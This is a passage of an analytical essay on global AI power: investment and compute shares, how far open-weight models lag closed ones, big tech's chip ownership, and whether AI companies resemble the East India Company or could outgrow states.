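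- American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. The Chinese government spends heavily too, an estimated $56 billion in 2025.
- The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. The data behind this figure cover only 10% to 20% of the world's large clusters of AI chips.
- Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States.
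- Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity.

The Council works for a government that openly seeks "American AI dominance", and this shows in some of its reasoning. It reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the rich countries of the G7, and links this to their forward-looking view of technology. But the growth it measures came before the partnership began in December 2025. The figures it collects from outside researchers are more useful than its interpretation of them.

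The American strategy also differs from the one that Davidson thinks would let a country outgrow the world. The White House wants dominance partly through technology exports, which would make other countries depend on American products but would also help them grow and learn. Usage figures suggest that the poorest countries could fall further behind even if nobody tried to exclude them.

### How quickly models spread

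Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The lag between these open-weight models and the best private ones is a rough measure of how fast AI spreads.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available private model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

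Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organization, found an average lag of four months during 2026 on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten when they are secret. Developers can train a model on public questions, so the longer figure may be more realistic. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

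Even a ten-month lag is very short by historical standards, since the United States and Germany took decades to catch up with British industry. The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and four years later a Chinese company was only months behind the best public models. We cannot tell how close it would have been without the restrictions. The Council reports that almost all Chinese models are trained on American hardware.

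A short lag may still matter if growth becomes fast enough. The table compares two otherwise identical economies, one three months behind the other.

| Time for output to double | How much more the leader produces |
|---|---|
| 28 years, as in rich countries growing at 2.5% a year | 0.6% |
| 4 years, as in some projections for full automation | 4% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 1 month | 700% |

Diffusion at its present speed would prevent a large gap in all but the most extreme of these cases. But the calculation assumes that a country three months behind in AI models is also three months behind in everything else, including chips and power stations.

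Diffusion also depends on developers' willingness to give their models away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that officials in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-run gap between open and closed models more to economics than to ability, since a company needs revenue to pay for its next model.

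### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their spending plans suggest they intend to stay ahead. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's count of what the five have promised to spend on data centres, leases, equipment and energy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

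The $3 trillion covers many years, as some of the leases run for 30. It also includes items unrelated to data centres, such as Amazon's deals for films and other content. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they take in, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the money may never pay off.

Chips matter more as AI does more of the work. If two countries run the same downloaded model and one has nine times as many chips, that country can run nine times as many copies. Under full automation, it would have roughly nine times as many workers. Publishing the model's weights would not narrow that gap.

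Most of the companies that own AI chips don't build the best-known models. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. It estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Power within the industry is therefore more divided than chip ownership is, because the model builders need the cloud companies' chips and the cloud companies need customers.

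### The East India Company as a test

Some writers expect AI companies to acquire powers that now belong to states. In 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, described a "technopolar" order in which technology companies hold the kind of power that only states once held. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) notes that governments have responded with plans to control their own digital systems.

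The East India Company began as a trading company and became a state. In 1600 the English Crown gave it a monopoly of trade with Asia. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and by 1765 it controlled tax collection in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which had about 20 million people. Its army eventually outnumbered Britain's. In The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that contemporaries hardly noticed the change because it was gradual, and that technology companies are now repeating it in months. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes her warning that democracies risk permanent subordination to "unelected digital sovereigns."

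| What the East India Company had | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal monopoly | Several rivals, at home and abroad |
| Its own army | None, though some sell to armed forces |
| Power to tax millions of people | Customers, who can leave |
| Months of sailing between it and its government | Staff and buildings within reach of the police and courts |
| Knowledge of India that ministers lacked | Knowledge of AI that ministers lack |

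By this test, AI companies are far from being states. They resemble the Company mainly in what they know and in how much others may come to depend on them. A writer quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State* argues that modern corporations usually control systems that governments and economies need, instead of governing territory. A ministry that ran its tax office on one company's AI would find it hard to regulate that company. But it could switch to an open-weight model if one were only a few months behind, so diffusion limits the power of companies as well as countries.

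Stanger compares the East India Company's spread across India with DOGE's rapid entry into American public agencies. DOGE, the cost-cutting office that the billionaire Elon Musk led in early 2025, was part of the government and acted with the president's authority, so her main modern example is weaker than her historical one.

The British state took 85 years to regain full control of the East India Company after it began regulating it. The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a government loan, and Parliament began to regulate it the following year. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, but the Company lost its army and territory only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Even then, the people of India did not gain a say in how Britain governed them.

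Davidson considers it unlikely but possible that a company could instead outgrow every state. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would still need factories, robots and power stations, and the world already has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year, which would require the monopoly to last nine years, but he later came to think faster doubling more plausible. A three-month lead, like the one Raschka measured, would allow three monthly doublings, to $8 trillion, or about 2% of the world's total.

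### Whether concentration slows innovation

Frey thinks that concentration weakens the innovation that creates a lead, and that rich market economies can suffer from the same lack of independent experimentation he saw in the Soviet Union. His main example is Japan, where large, coordinated companies were good at improving known products. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things. When the most valuable new products became software, Japan's close-knit groups of companies fell behind.

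The United States did better, in Frey's account, partly because it used antitrust law against its dominant companies. The government pressed IBM to sell software separately from its computers and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, which left room for the start-ups that built the internet economy. He worries that American incumbents are now shutting out new competitors by lobbying for rules that favour them and using contracts that stop employees from joining rivals.

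Some of his evidence about AI is already out of date. He wrote in September 2025 that language models had grown 10,000-fold and still scored only about 5% on a reasoning test, which suggested that scale was reaching its limits. Since then, a few very well-funded developers have produced the best models, and these have improved quickly. The leading score on the index that Raschka uses rose from 323 to 368 in the six months to December 2026. But these developers compete fiercely with one another, so their progress does not show that a monopolist would do as well.

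If Frey is right, a country that tried to outgrow the world could weaken its own innovation. To stop its technology from spreading, the government would have to control what its companies sold, whom they hired and what they published, and Frey credits those freedoms for American innovation. But his cases come from economies in which people did the research. A company that could run a million AI researchers might try many ideas at once without needing rivals. However, copies of one model might share the same blind spots, and the same few managers would still decide which ideas to fund.
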